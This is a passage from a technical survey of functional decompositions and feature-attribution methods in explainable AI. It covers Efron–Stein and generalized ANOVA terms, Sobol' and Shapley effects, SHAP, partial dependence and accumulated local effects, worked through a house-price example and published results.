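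With more features the condition becomes strict, and Il Idrissi and colleagues seem too generous in calling their assumptions "very mild". Suppose three standard normal features have the same positive correlation r between each pair. The cosine is r between two single features, r√(2/(1 + r)) between one feature and the other two together, and r/(1 + r) between two overlapping pairs. The matrix is then positive definite only if r is below 1/3, and many real tables have stronger correlations. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Any polynomial of these three features has a unique decomposition at every positive r below 1, so the theorem often fails to guarantee a decomposition that exists.

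### Slanted projections

The conditional mean m_S is a projection in the geometric sense. It drops a perpendicular from f onto the space of functions of X_S. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the new terms through projections that arrive at a slant. Write M_S for the sum of the constant and all terms for subsets of S. Then M_S projects f onto the same space as m_S, but parallel to all the remaining terms. The generalized terms obey

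f_S = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) M_T,

which is the Efron–Stein formula with M_T in place of m_T. The bookkeeping of 1981 survives, and only the quantities that go into it change. In the town, M_1 is 378 for large houses and m_1 is 394.

Averaging over cases that share the values x_T gives an estimate of m_T but not of M_T, which depends on the other terms through a set of coupled equations. Rahman notes that Hooker's method of solving these equations can become prohibitive even with a moderate number of variables. Ferrere and colleagues have since found explicit building blocks for each term when the density is bounded.

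Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that the two versions of the formula agree for every function only if the features are independent. They also note that hierarchical orthogonality is itself a choice. Their proof builds the decomposition from small sets of features to large ones, and at each step it takes the part perpendicular to all functions of the smaller subsets. Choosing another complement at each step would give a different decomposition that is equally exact and unique. The argument for the perpendicular one is that it leaves in an interaction only what smaller sets cannot explain.

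### Shares of variance with a covariance part

Since terms for sets that do not contain one another may still overlap, their variances do not add up to the variance of f. Chastaing and colleagues assign the covariances to the terms as well. The sensitivity index of a set S is

(Var(f_S) + sum over T of Cov(f_S, f_T)) / Var(f),

where T runs over the sets that neither contain S nor lie inside it. Li and Rabitz use the same two ingredients and call them the structural and the correlative part. The indices always add up to 1, and if the features are independent they reduce to Sobol' indices. The variance of the town's prices splits as follows.

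| Term | Variance part | Covariance part | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 68.1% | 13.6% | 81.7% |
| Rooms | 4.3% | 13.6% | 17.9% |
| Interaction | 0.4% | 0 | 0.4% |

More than three quarters of the index for rooms comes from covariance with floor area. The variance of f includes the covariance of the two main effects twice, and the definition assigns one copy to each feature. The data do not show that this equal division is the right one.

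Chastaing and colleagues tested the indices on f = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2, with correlated features and 50 simulated samples of 1,000 cases each. Their estimates averaged 42 and 41 percent for the main effects and 17 percent for the interaction. Estimates of the usual Sobol' indices for the same model were 64, 65 and 41 percent, which add up to 170 percent.

They calculated the new indices as 39, 39 and 22 percent, and attributed the gap between the calculated and estimated interaction shares to estimation error. But the calculation takes X_1 and X_2 as the main effects and X_1X_2 minus its mean as the interaction. That interaction is not orthogonal to X_1², so it violates their orthogonality condition, for the same reason that the product of two normals needs squares in its main effects. Adding the best multiple of X_1² + X_2² to the main effects lowers the interaction's share to about 17 percent,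 so the estimate was probably closer to the true value than the calculated 22 percent.

The indices are hardest to interpret when covariances are negative. Suppose a model scores houses by f = X_1 − 0.5X_2, where X_1 is size, X_2 is the heating bill, both are standard normal, and their correlation is 0.5. The variance of f is 0.75. The heating term has variance 0.25 and covariance −0.25 with the size term, so its index is zero and the index for size is 100 percent. Dropping every feature with an index of zero would therefore remove one that the model uses. If the coefficient of X_2 were −0.3, the indices would be −7.6 percent for the heating bill and 107.6 percent for size.

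A negative index means that the term offsets variation that comes from other terms. Large houses, for example, score higher for their size but lose some of that to their heating bills. A feature with a negative index does not necessarily matter less than one with an index of zero, so the variance and covariance parts should be reported separately. In the example with −0.5, the variance part for heating is 33 percent and the covariance part is −33 percent. The variance parts can also add up to more than the whole, here 167 percent. Bastian and Rabitz state that they sum to less than 1 under dependence, but this is true only when the covariances sum to a positive number.

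In numerical examples, Rahman found that the correlations alone could alter the indices enough to change the ranking of the variables.

Il Idrissi and colleagues propose a non-negative measure of dependence, defined as the variance of the difference between a term and the orthogonal projection of f onto the space that contains the term. For a main effect, that projection is the Efron–Stein main effect. In the town, the two versions of the main effect differ by 96 − 80 = 16 for floor area and 84 − 20 = 64 for rooms, so the measure is 16² = 256 and 64² = 4,096. These numbers are not shares and do not add up to the variance of the price, but they show where the effects overlap. Of the 84 thousand euros that the 1981 formula credits to having four rooms, 64 thousand come from the size of the houses that have them.

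## 2014–2026: Credit for single features through Shapley values

Most people who ask for an explanation want one number per feature, with the numbers adding up to the whole. The variance and covariance parts of the generalized terms do not provide this, because interactions remain separate entries and some indices can be negative. The Shapley value gives one number per feature under any dependence, and analysts apply it to both single predictions and the variance of a model's output.

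### Sobol' indices under dependence

Analysts commonly measure importance with the indices that Ilya Sobol' defined in 1993 for independent features. The first-order index of X_i is Var(m_i)/Var(f), the share of the variance that the best prediction of f from X_i alone explains. The total index, which Homma and Saltelli added in 1996, is V_i/Var(f), the share that remains unexplained when we know all the other features.

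With independent features, the first-order indices add up to at most 100 percent and the total indices to at least 100 percent, as Cho and Joseph show in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026). Dividing the Efron–Stein inequality by Var(f) gives the bound on the total indices.

When features are dependent, a feature can explain more of the variance on its own than is lost by dropping it. For the sum of two standard normal features with correlation 0.9, either feature alone explains 95 percent of the variance, and dropping either one loses 5 percent. These figures are correct, but the first adds up to 190 percent over the two features and the second to 10 percent, so neither divides the variance between them. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, found that even the two indices together can give a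 misleading measure of how sensitive an output is to dependent inputs.

### The Shapley rule

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. It needs a value v(S) for every possible team S, with zero for the empty team. The members join one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which the team's value rises when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all orders. In a formula for d members,

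φ_i = sum over all S without i of (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d!) × (v(S and i) − v(S)).

The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the members and set v(S) = m_S − f_∅, the change in the best guess when we learn the features in S. The large house with four rooms has a predicted price of 400. If we learn the floor area first, the guess rises from 298 to 394, and the room count then raises it to 400, so floor area gets a credit of 96 and rooms get 6. If we learn the room count first, the guess rises from 298 to 382 and then to 400, so rooms get 84 and floor area gets 18. The averages are 57 for floor area and 45 for rooms, which add up to the 102 by which this house's predicted price exceeds the average.

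Owen and Prieur list four properties of this rule, and Shapley proved that no other rule has all four. The credits add up to the value of the full team. Two members who add the same amount to every team receive the same credit, and a member who adds nothing to any team receives nothing. If one adds two games together, each member's credits add too. Shapley's theorem applies only after someone has chosen v, and most of the disagreement over Shapley explanations is about that choice.

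### Why every term splits equally

The Shapley value has a simple relation to the Efron–Stein formula: it divides each term equally among the features in it. To see why, follow a single term f_T while the features arrive in random order. The conditional mean of a set is the sum of the terms for all its subsets, so f_T enters the running guess when the last member of T arrives, and that member receives all of it. Each of the |T| members is equally likely to be last. Averaged over all orders, each one receives f_T/|T|, and so

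φ_i = sum over all sets T that contain i of f_T/|T|.

The argument uses only the partial sums, which hold under any dependence. For the large house, the conditional terms are +96, +84 and −78. Adding half of the interaction, −39, to each of the first two terms gives 57 and 45, as before.

Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) explain in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* that the identity holds for any choice of v. Economists had already named the terms Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi's 1963 work. Herren and colleagues credit the AI model Claude with pointing out the link to Harsanyi.

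Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg develop the same connection in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022). Each choice of v corresponds to one decomposition of f, and vice versa. The value of a set is the sum of the terms that involve only variables in that set. People who disagree about which Shapley values to use therefore also disagree about which terms to split among the features.

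For the large house, the three sets of terms in earlier sections give the following credits.

| Terms | Floor area | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| From conditional means | +57 | +45 |
| From marginal means | +81 | +21 |
| Generalized functional ANOVA | +81 | +21 |

The last two rows agree because, in this town, the two sets of terms differ only by constants. The rows would differ for the product of two correlated normals.

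### Credits for two correlated features

For X_1 + X_2 at correlation 0.5, the conditional main effect of feature 1 is 1.5x_1 and the interaction is −0.5(x_1 + x_2). Half of the interaction goes to each feature, so

φ_1 = 1.5x_1 − 0.25(x_1 + x_2) = 1.25x_1 − 0.25x_2.

By symmetry, φ_2 = 1.25x_2 − 0.25x_1, and the two credits add up to x_1 + x_2. With marginal means, the credits would be x_1 and x_2.

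Suppose x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 0. Feature 2 has its average value, but its credit is −0.5. If we learn x_2 first, our guess of the model's output stays at 0, so feature 2 gets a credit of 0. If we learn x_1 first, the guess rises to 3, because a high x_1 usually comes with a high x_2. Learning x_2 then lowers the guess to 2, so feature 2 gets −1. Its Shapley value is the average of 0 and −1, which is negative because x_2 is lower than x_1 led us to expect.

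Now let f = X_1, with X_2 unused. The terms for feature 1, feature 2 and their interaction are x_1, 0.5x_2 and −0.5x_2. Feature 2 receives 0.5x_2 − 0.25x_2 = 0.25x_2, and feature 1 receives x_1 − 0.25x_2. The rule that a member who adds nothing receives nothing still holds, because x_2 improves the guess about x_1 when it arrives first.

### Sharing the variance

In 2014, Art Owen applied the Shapley rule to variance, with v(S) = Var(m_S), the variance that the features in S explain. He proved that when features are independent, a feature's credit lies between its first-order and total Sobol' indices. Song and colleagues extended the method to dependent features and named the credits Shapley effects.

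If X_1 and X_2 have unit variance and correlation 0.5, their sum has variance 3. Each feature alone contributes 2.25, and the pair contributes −1.5. The pair's contribution is split equally between the features, so each Shapley effect is 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5, or 50 percent of the variance.

A set's contribution can be negative, as here, but a Shapley effect cannot. The Shapley effect of feature i is an average of the changes in explained variance from learning that feature, and those changes are never negative. The conditional mean m_S is the average of m_(S and i) among cases that share x_S, so the difference between the two is uncorrelated with m_S. Learning feature i therefore raises the explained variance by exactly the variance of that difference.

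Shapley effects resolve the case that made the generalized indices hard to interpret. When a model scores houses by size minus half the heating bill, the heating bill has a generalized index of zero, although the model uses it. Its Shapley effect is 12.5 percent, and the Shapley effect of size is 87.5 percent. Owen and Prieur consider negative indices a conceptual flaw, because a feature that the function does not use would rank above one that it does use.

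With two features, each feature's Shapley effect is always the average of its first-order and total indices. The variance of the town's prices splits as follows.

| Share of the variance | Floor area | Rooms | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 98.1% | 75.1% | 173.2% |
| Total index | 24.9% | 1.9% | 26.8% |
| Shapley effect | 61.5% | 38.5% | 100% |

Song and colleagues proved that the Shapley effects stay the same if we define the value of a set as the variance that remains when we know every feature outside it. A feature's gain under one definition equals its gain under the other when the features are added in reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders.

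A feature's Shapley effect also summarises its credits for single predictions, because it equals the covariance of those credits with the output. Each credit is a weighted sum of conditional means m_S, and the error f − m_S is uncorrelated with m_S, so the covariance of m_S with f equals Var(m_S). For f = X_1 and r = 0.5, the credit of the unused feature is 0.25x_2. Its covariance with x_1 is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which matches Owen and Prieur's formula for its Shapley effect, r²/2.

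Shapley effects exist whenever the conditional means do, even if some combinations of features never occur. Owen and Prieur give the example of the weight of sea turtles, with one feature for whether a turtle is bearing eggs and another for whether it is male. No turtle is both. If 20 percent bear eggs, 50 percent are male, and both groups outweigh the remaining females by the same amount, their formula attributes 34 percent of the variance in weight to bearing eggs and 66 percent to sex.

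### SHAP

In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee turned Shapley's rule into SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), software for explaining predictions. To value a set of features, SHAP holds them at their values in the case being explained, fills in the other features from a sample of background cases, and averages the model's predictions. This average is the marginal mean, although Lundberg and Lee's theory starts from the conditional mean and treats the marginal mean as an approximation to it.

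Evaluating every set takes too long when a model has many features. SHAP therefore evaluates only some of them, starting with the smallest and the largest, and recovers the credits by weighted regression. Herren and colleagues show that the sets with one feature and the sets missing one feature (40 sets for 20 features) are enough if the model contains only main effects and pair interactions. This is because a feature added first is credited with its main effect, and a feature added last is credited with its main effect plus all its pair interactions. The average of the two is the main effect plus half of each of those interactions, which is the Shapley value.

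Herren and colleagues also tested how much the background distribution matters. For f = −2X_1 + 1.5X_2 + 0.5X_3 and a case with all three features equal to 1, independent standard normal features give credits of −2, 1.5 and 0.5. With pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.75, the conditional credits are −0.39, −0.03 and 0.41, so the second feature gets almost no credit despite its large positive coefficient. They conclude that there is no general answer to which Shapley value is right, because the choice of distribution is part of what the value means.

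### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The strongest case against the conditional version is the example f = X_1 with x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 2, where the output equals its average. At correlation 0.5, the conditional credits are +0.5 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 1. A reader would think that feature 2 raised the output, although the model doesn't use it.

Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, trace the problem to a confusion between observing a value and setting it, a distinction from Judea Pearl's work on causality. We can set a program's inputs directly, and setting x_2 leaves x_1 unchanged. They therefore consider SHAP's marginal calculation correct and its conditional justification mistaken. In their view, researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating conditional means made it worse.

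Mase and colleagues want methods to allow credit for features that a model does not use. They study COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Race is not an input, and the researchers have only the program's predictions. Conditional Shapley values can show how far the predictions vary with race through features the program does use. Marginal Shapley values would give race zero credit by construction, however strongly the predictions differed between racial groups.

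Conditional credit, however, cannot show whether a feature matters directly or through other features, and adding correlated columns can dilute it. If d columns are identical, each receives 1/d of the credit, even if the model uses only one. A company that wanted a feature to look unimportant could add unused columns that are strongly correlated with it.

Shapley effects have the same property, and Cho and Joseph call it a serious issue. In their example, f = X_1 + X_2 + 0.001X_3, where X_3 has correlation 0.9 with X_1 and X_2 is independent of both. Although X_3 barely affects the output, its Shapley effect is 20 percent. They favour the proportional marginal effects that Herin and colleagues proposed in 2024, which give X_3 a share of 0.00005 percent.

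For two features, this method divides the variance in proportion to the total Sobol' indices. An unused feature has a total index of zero, so it receives nothing. For the sum b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 of two correlated normals, the shares are proportional to b_1² and b_2² for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. In the town, floor area receives 92.9 percent and rooms 7.1 percent, which is close to the Shapley effects of 93.5 and 6.5 percent in the town where all four kinds of house are equally common.

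The method has its own weakness near perfect correlation. Let f = X_1 again. The share of X_2 is zero at any correlation below 1. At exactly 1, both total indices are zero, so the rule splits the variance equally and the share of X_2 jumps to 50 percent. The Shapley effect of X_2, r²/2, approaches 50 percent smoothly. In real data, noise also makes the estimated total index of an unused feature positive. Cho and Joseph therefore first select the features that seem to matter and then divide the variance among only those.

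The disagreement over whether unused variables should get credit is older than SHAP. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging each variable's gain in explained variance over all orders in which variables can be added to a linear regression. Feldman proposed a proportional alternative in 2005 because the first method gives credit to unused variables. An engineer who wants to know which inputs a simulator needs has good reason to prefer Feldman's method, but someone auditing predictions for indirect discrimination needs the credit it removes.

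### Predictions for cases that cannot occur

The marginal version inherits the marginal mean's defect of running the model on impossible cases. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, object that this can give strongly correlated features implausibly large credits.

Mase and colleagues isolate the problem with a function of three yes-or-no features, where the combination yes, yes, no cannot occur. The function equals 1 for that combination and 0 for all others, so its output is 0 for everyone in the population and all conditional credits are zero. Suppose the other seven combinations are equally common. For a person with three yeses, the marginal version gives +0.10 to each of the first two features and −0.19 to the third. These credits are nonzero only because the marginal version uses the function's value at a combination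 that no real person has.

Someone could also exploit the gap. Mase and colleagues cite Slack and others (2020), who showed that an algorithm can make unfair predictions for real people and still appear fair in SHAP explanations, because it behaves differently on the artificial cases.

Defenders of the marginal version can answer that the program really does respond this way to the impossible combination, and that an engineer who worries about corrupted records should know about it. They can add that the objection depends on the model. For a linear model, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the marginal credit of a feature as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Impossible cases do no harm there, because a linear function has the same coefficients everywhere. The objection is stronger for more flexible models, because their predictions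 for unseen combinations are less meaningful.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use the marginal or the conditional version. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use the marginal version by default. Software for the conditional version has to estimate the conditional means from data, and it reports importances without confidence intervals that have been proven accurate.

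Ease of reading may favour the marginal approach. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several versions and found the clearest to be the one that draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution. That version produces even more impossible cases than the ordinary marginal version, so an explanation that analysts find clear can still describe cases that never happen.

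Other researchers use knowledge of how the features relate. *RelShap* (2026) considers a linear function of two features, the first of which determines the second, as a postcode determines a city. Knowing the postcode is enough to know both inputs, but knowing only the city is not, so half of the second feature's marginal credit moves to the first.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) bases credit on what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world, where the change may alter other features. It splits each feature's credit into a direct and an indirect part. If education affects income and a loan model uses both, education gets indirect credit through income, but income gets none through education.

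*cc-Shapley* (2026) also warns that the conditioning in conditional means can create associations with no causal basis. For example, two unrelated causes of the same illness become correlated among people who have the illness. All causal versions require users to supply a diagram of what affects what, and the credits can be no more reliable than the diagram.

### Exact credits in quadratic time

If a model already consists of separate terms, its Shapley values can be computed by dividing each term equally among its features, without computing the value of any set of features. But 100 features produce about 10^30 terms. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues avoided this problem for one class of models in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, presented in 2026.

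A Gaussian process is a model that gives each prediction as a normal distribution, which shows how uncertain the prediction is. Mohammadi and colleagues study Gaussian processes that have a term f_S for every set S of features. The average prediction is a weighted sum over the training cases. Each training case's contribution to f_S is a product with one factor for each feature in S, multiplied by a scale factor that depends only on the size of S.

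The credit of feature i is the sum of these products over all sets that contain i, each divided by the size of its set. Every product includes the factor for i, so we can take it out. For each size q, this leaves the sum of all products of q factors from the other features. Newton's identities let us compute these sums without listing the products. For pairs, the sum is half the difference between the square of the factors' sum and the sum of their squares. With the factors 1, 2 and 3, that is (36 − 14)/2 = 11, which equals 2 + 3 + 6. Sums of larger products follow by recursion, and the total work grows with the square of the number of features.

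In tests on models trained on 500 cases with 22 features, adding the terms one by one took more than 2,600 seconds, while the recursion took 0.62 seconds. With 25 features, adding the terms one by one did not finish in five hours. The recursion handled 100 features in a few seconds.

Because the predictions are distributions, the credits are too. Mohammadi and colleagues trained a model on the energy use of 768 buildings and explained its prediction for one building. Two features had similar average credits, but one credit was much more uncertain than the other. The joint distribution of the credits also gives the probability that one feature matters more than another for that building.

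The speed depends on defining v, the value of a set of features, as the sum of the model's terms that involve only those features, with each term averaging to zero over each of its features separately. If this averaging uses each feature's own distribution, the value of a set is the average prediction when the features outside it vary independently, which is the version that the analysts found clearest. The method also gives exact credits for correlated features, but these are marginal credits. Its division of the variance likewise describes a population in which the features are independent.

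## 2016–2026: Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Shapley values split the terms of a decomposition among the features, but analysts often want to see a term itself, for example as a curve that shows how the predicted price changes with floor area. The usual curve, partial dependence, plots marginal means. Accumulated local effects, introduced in 2016, add up small changes in the prediction. Both methods extend to full decompositions, with one term for every set of features, and neither uses the conditional mean of the output.

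### Two recursions for partial dependence

Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence, the marginal mean PD_S of a set of features S, in 2001, but did not turn it into a decomposition. Iwasawa and Matsumori point out that the H-statistic, a measure of interaction strength that Friedman and Popescu proposed in 2008, implicitly relies on such a decomposition, and they write out the recursion for it. The constant is the mean of f. Each other term is PD_S minus the terms for all smaller non-empty subsets of S, shifted by a constant so that it averages to zero. In the town, marginal means gave +72, +12 and +18 for the large house with four rooms, and the shift changes these to +80, +20 and +2. The squared H-statistic is the interaction's share of the variance of PD_12, which is 36/9,396 or 0.4 percent here.

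With three features this recursion can go wrong. Iwasawa and Matsumori take f = x_1x_2x_3, where X_1 = U, X_2 = U + V and X_3 = W, and U, V and W are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of X_1X_2 is 1, so PD_3 = x_3. All other partial dependences for one or two features are zero, because each contains the average of a single feature or of two independent ones. The recursion then gives

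f_13 = PD_13 − f_1 − f_3 = 0 − 0 − x_3 = −x_3.

The term f_13 = −x_3 is supposed to be the interaction between features 1 and 3, but it does not depend on x_1. The term f_23 is also −x_3, and the three-way term has to be x_1x_2x_3 + x_3 for the terms to add up to the original function.

The recursion wrongly subtracts the main effect x_3 from PD_13, which does not contain it. This effect exists because X_1 and X_2 tend to have the same sign, and PD_13 removes it by fixing x_1 and letting X_2 vary without regard to x_1. Iwasawa and Matsumori's corrected recursion decomposes PD_13 itself and subtracts the main effects of PD_13 instead of those of f. Since PD_13 is zero, so is the interaction between x_1 and x_3. The corrected decomposition has only two non-zero terms, x_3 and x_1x_2x_3 − x_3. The two recursions agree whenever there are only two features or the features are independent.

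### Adding up local changes

Correcting the recursion does not cure the older defect of partial dependence, which is that it averages predictions for cases that hardly exist. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid this, and Apley and Zhu (2020) published the method in a journal under the same title. For a smooth function, the main effect of feature 1 is

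f_1(x_1) = integral from the lowest value up to x_1 of E[∂f/∂x_1 | X_1 = z] dz, minus a constant,

where ∂f/∂x_1 is the slope of f in the direction of x_1 and the constant makes the term average to zero.

In practice, the curve is estimated from differences in predictions, without derivatives. The analyst divides the range of floor area into short intervals, such as 95 to 100 m². For each house in that interval, the model predicts the price at 95 m² and at 100 m², keeping the house's actual number of rooms. The average difference between the two predictions is the local effect in that interval. Adding up the local effects, starting from the smallest floor area, gives the curve.

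The method therefore never requires a predicted price for a 30 m² flat with ten rooms. Taking differences also cancels the other features' contributions. If f = x_1 + x_2², the two predictions for a case differ only by the width of the interval, so the accumulated curve is a straight line in x_1 however strongly the features are correlated. The conditional mean is x_1 plus the average of X_2² at that value of x_1.

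For a pair of features, the method measures how much the effect of a step in x_1 differs between two neighbouring values of x_2, and accumulates these differences. It then subtracts the accumulated main effects of the result, the same correction used for partial dependence.

Apley compared accumulated local effects, partial dependence and conditional-mean curves on f = x_1 + x_2². A decision tree with 100 leaves was fitted to 200 cases scattered closely around the line x_2 = x_1. The accumulated curves came close to the true line and parabola. The partial dependence of x_1 was far too high at small values, because the training data had no cases with small x_1 and large x_2, and the tree overestimated the output there. The two conditional-mean curves nearly coincided, since each mixed the effects of both features. With neural networks trained on 50 simulated datasets, the accumulated curves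 were accurate every time, while partial dependence was often badly wrong.

Unlike these tests, a real application has no known right answer. Apley trained a network on 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, with temperature and "feeling temperature" among the features. The partial dependence curve for feeling temperature keeps rising even above 40 °C, while the accumulated curve peaks at about 26 °C and then falls, which Apley finds more sensible. The accumulated curve probably describes cyclists better, but partial dependence may still describe the network accurately, because the network could well predict many rentals for a cool hour that feels like 40 °C.

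Accumulated curves also take less computation. An accumulated main effect needs two predictions per case, or about 35,000 for the bicycle data, while partial dependence at 100 points needs 1.7 million. For a pair of features on the same grid, the accumulated version took less than a second on Apley's laptop and partial dependence took about eight minutes.

Apley warns against reading an accumulated local effects curve as a forecast of what happens when one feature varies over its whole range while the others stay fixed. When features are strongly correlated, most of that path lies outside the data. The curve adds up small changes estimated from different cases at different points.

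### Four main effects for one product

Partial dependence and accumulated local effects give different main effects for f = X_1X_2 when the features are standard normal with nonzero correlation r. The derivative of f with respect to x_1 is x_2, which has mean rz given X_1 = z. Integrating rz from 0 to x_1 gives rx_1²/2, and centering gives the accumulated main effect (r/2)(x_1² − 1). The partial dependence on x_1 is x_1E[X_2] = 0. Like the accumulated effect, the main effects from the Efron–Stein formula and hierarchical orthogonality are multiples of x_1² − 1, as derived in earlier sections.

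| Method | Coefficient of x_1² − 1 | At r = 0.5 | Interaction's variance relative to that of f, at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efron–Stein formula | r | 0.5 | 40% |
| Hierarchical orthogonality | r/(1 + r²) | 0.4 | 36% |
| Accumulated local effects | r/2 | 0.25 | 45% |
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 100% |

None of the coefficients is a miscalculation. Take a case with x_1 = 2, where x_1² − 1 is 3.

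The coefficient 0.5 applies when someone learns that x_1 = 2 and wants to guess the output. Their best guess rises by 1.5, from the overall mean of 0.5 to 2.

The coefficient 0.4 suits someone who wants to approximate f by a constant plus one function of each feature. The sum of this form with the smallest expected squared error contains the term 0.4(x_1² − 1), which equals 1.2 here. This is also why the interaction has the smallest variance in the table.

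The coefficient 0.25 describes how the output responds to small changes in x_1 alone, among cases that already have roughly the given value of x_1. Between x_1 = 0 and x_1 = 2 these responses add up to 1, while the conditional mean rises by 2. The other half comes from x_2, which is higher on average when x_1 is higher.

The coefficient 0 applies when someone can set x_1 to the same value for everybody. Setting x_1 to 2, for example, would make the average output 2 times the average of X_2, which is zero, and any other value would also give zero.

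The order in the table is the same at every positive correlation below 1. As r approaches 1, accumulated local effects and hierarchical orthogonality both approach 0.5.

Apley considers the disagreement between 0.25 and 0 largely academic, since nobody should read main effects on their own when the interaction is this strong. That advice is sound for someone who can look at both features together. All four interactions equal x_1x_2 plus functions of single features, so they all give the same change in the effect of x_1 as x_2 varies. But a reader who sees only the main-effect curves would get a flat line from one method and a parabola from the other three.

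### Six requirements

Iwasawa and Matsumori approach the choice from the other end and list what any decomposition into main effects and interactions should satisfy.

1. The constant is the mean of f, and every other term averages to zero.
2. If f is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature of S, then f_S is zero.
3. If f depends only on the features in S, the terms for subsets of S add up to f.
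4. Decomposing the term f_S again returns f_S as the term for S.
5. Decomposing f_S again gives zero for every other set.
6. If the features are independent, the terms for subsets of S add up to the marginal mean of S.

Together, the first three guarantee that if a function is a sum of functions of single features, its main effects are those functions minus their means, and it has no interactions. The fourth and fifth express the idea that a term cannot be decomposed further.

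Their main theorem applies to any starting rule that turns f into a function of x_S and satisfies weaker versions of the second and third requirements. Subtracting the result's own lower-order terms gives a function that meets the first five requirements, and an extra condition on the starting rule ensures the sixth. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects both qualify as starting rules.

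| Method | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Accumulated local effects | all six |
| Partial dependence, corrected recursion | all six |
| Partial dependence, naive recursion | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| Efron–Stein formula | 1, 3, 6 |
| Other features fixed at typical values | 1 to 5 |

The naive recursion fails the fourth and fifth requirements because it produces terms like −x_3, which are main effects when decomposed again. The Efron–Stein formula fails the second requirement because it gives x_1 + x_2 an interaction, −r(x_1 + x_2). Decomposing that interaction again yields main effects and another interaction, so the formula also fails the fourth and fifth.

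The last row of the table shows what the sixth requirement adds. One can define a feature's main effect by varying that feature while fixing all the others at their average or median. The resulting terms are simple, but they do not reflect how the function behaves when the other features take different values, even if the features are independent. Iwasawa and Matsumori concede that it is debatable whether a decomposition needs such a strong condition.

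### Testing the generalized functional ANOVA

The generalized functional ANOVA, which defines its terms by hierarchical orthogonality, is missing from the table because Iwasawa and Matsumori reject it. They say it does not guarantee the right terms for additive functions such as x_1 + x_2, and cite Apley and Zhu in support.

This seems to be a mistake. Apley criticises decompositions with uncorrelated main effects, which cannot have x_1 and x_2 as main effects if the features are correlated. But hierarchical orthogonality allows correlated main effects, as Apley notes in the same discussion. For two correlated normal features, it gives the main effects x_1 and x_2 and no interaction.

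The method meets all six requirements, provided its terms exist and are unique. The first holds by definition. The second and third hold because if a function does not use a feature, every term involving that feature is zero, and adding two functions adds their terms. A single term f_S, with all other terms zero, already satisfies hierarchical orthogonality, so decomposing it again changes nothing. When the features are independent, the terms are those of the Efron–Stein formula, and their partial sums are the marginal means.

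The list therefore admits at least four methods, with coefficients of 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0 for the product at correlation 0.5. Iwasawa and Matsumori construct the method with coefficient 0.5. It takes the difference between the output and what the output would be if x_1 had a typical value, and averages this difference over cases with X_1 = x_1. With 0 as the typical value, the difference for the product is x_1X_2, which averages to rx_1², as in the Efron–Stein formula. For x_1 + x_2 the difference is x_1, so the method handles additive functions correctly. The requirements can rule out a method that reports nonexistent interactions, but they do not determine how to divide a real interaction between correlated features.

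### How much of the population enters

Fumagalli and colleagues order decompositions by how strongly the distribution of the features affects them. The baseline version, which replaces each absent feature with a single reference value, is affected least. The marginal version comes next, and the conditional version, which fully reflects the dependence between features, is affected most. If f is linear, the baseline version with each feature's average as its reference value equals the marginal version, even when the features are correlated.

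Accumulated local effects use the conditional distribution only to average slopes, so they do not fit neatly on this scale. Any part of f that does not involve a feature has zero slope in that feature and drops out before the averaging.

One of their experiments shows what happens as correlation grows. Four standard normal features all have the same correlation with one another, and a model learns the function

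2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3,

which does not use the fourth feature. For the case in which all four features equal 1, the conditional main effects at correlation 0.9 are nearly equal. Working them out from the formula gives 6.5 for each of the three features in use and 6.4 for the unused one. The marginal main effect of the unused feature is zero.

If we instead measure how much the best prediction changes when a feature is added last, the conditional version assigns almost no importance to any feature. The first feature gets 0.14, because the other three already predict it well. An analyst who used only the conditional version could conclude that every feature matters greatly or that none does, depending on the order in which features are added.

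### Comparing two populations

If the terms depend on the population, they can change when the population changes, even if nothing else does. This matters to researchers who ask why an average outcome differs between two groups. For example, one hospital may have lower mortality than another because it gives better care or because it admits healthier patients.

Economists answer such questions with the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which assumes that the outcome is a linear function of the features. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, extend it to other models. They decompose each population's prediction function using that population's distribution of features, then compare the functions term by term. A good method should find no difference between identical functions.

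The generalized functional ANOVA fails this test. Suppose a second town has the same price function, but all four kinds of house are equally common there. Its average price is 290 thousand euros instead of 298, and the difference is entirely due to the mix of houses. In the second town, the interaction is +10 for small houses with two rooms and large houses with four, and −10 for the others. This interaction averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 over the first town's houses, whereas the first town's own interaction averages zero over them. The comparison therefore attributes a difference of 8 thousand euros to how the two towns price combinations of size and rooms, although their price function is the same, and offsets it with a difference of −8 in the constant.

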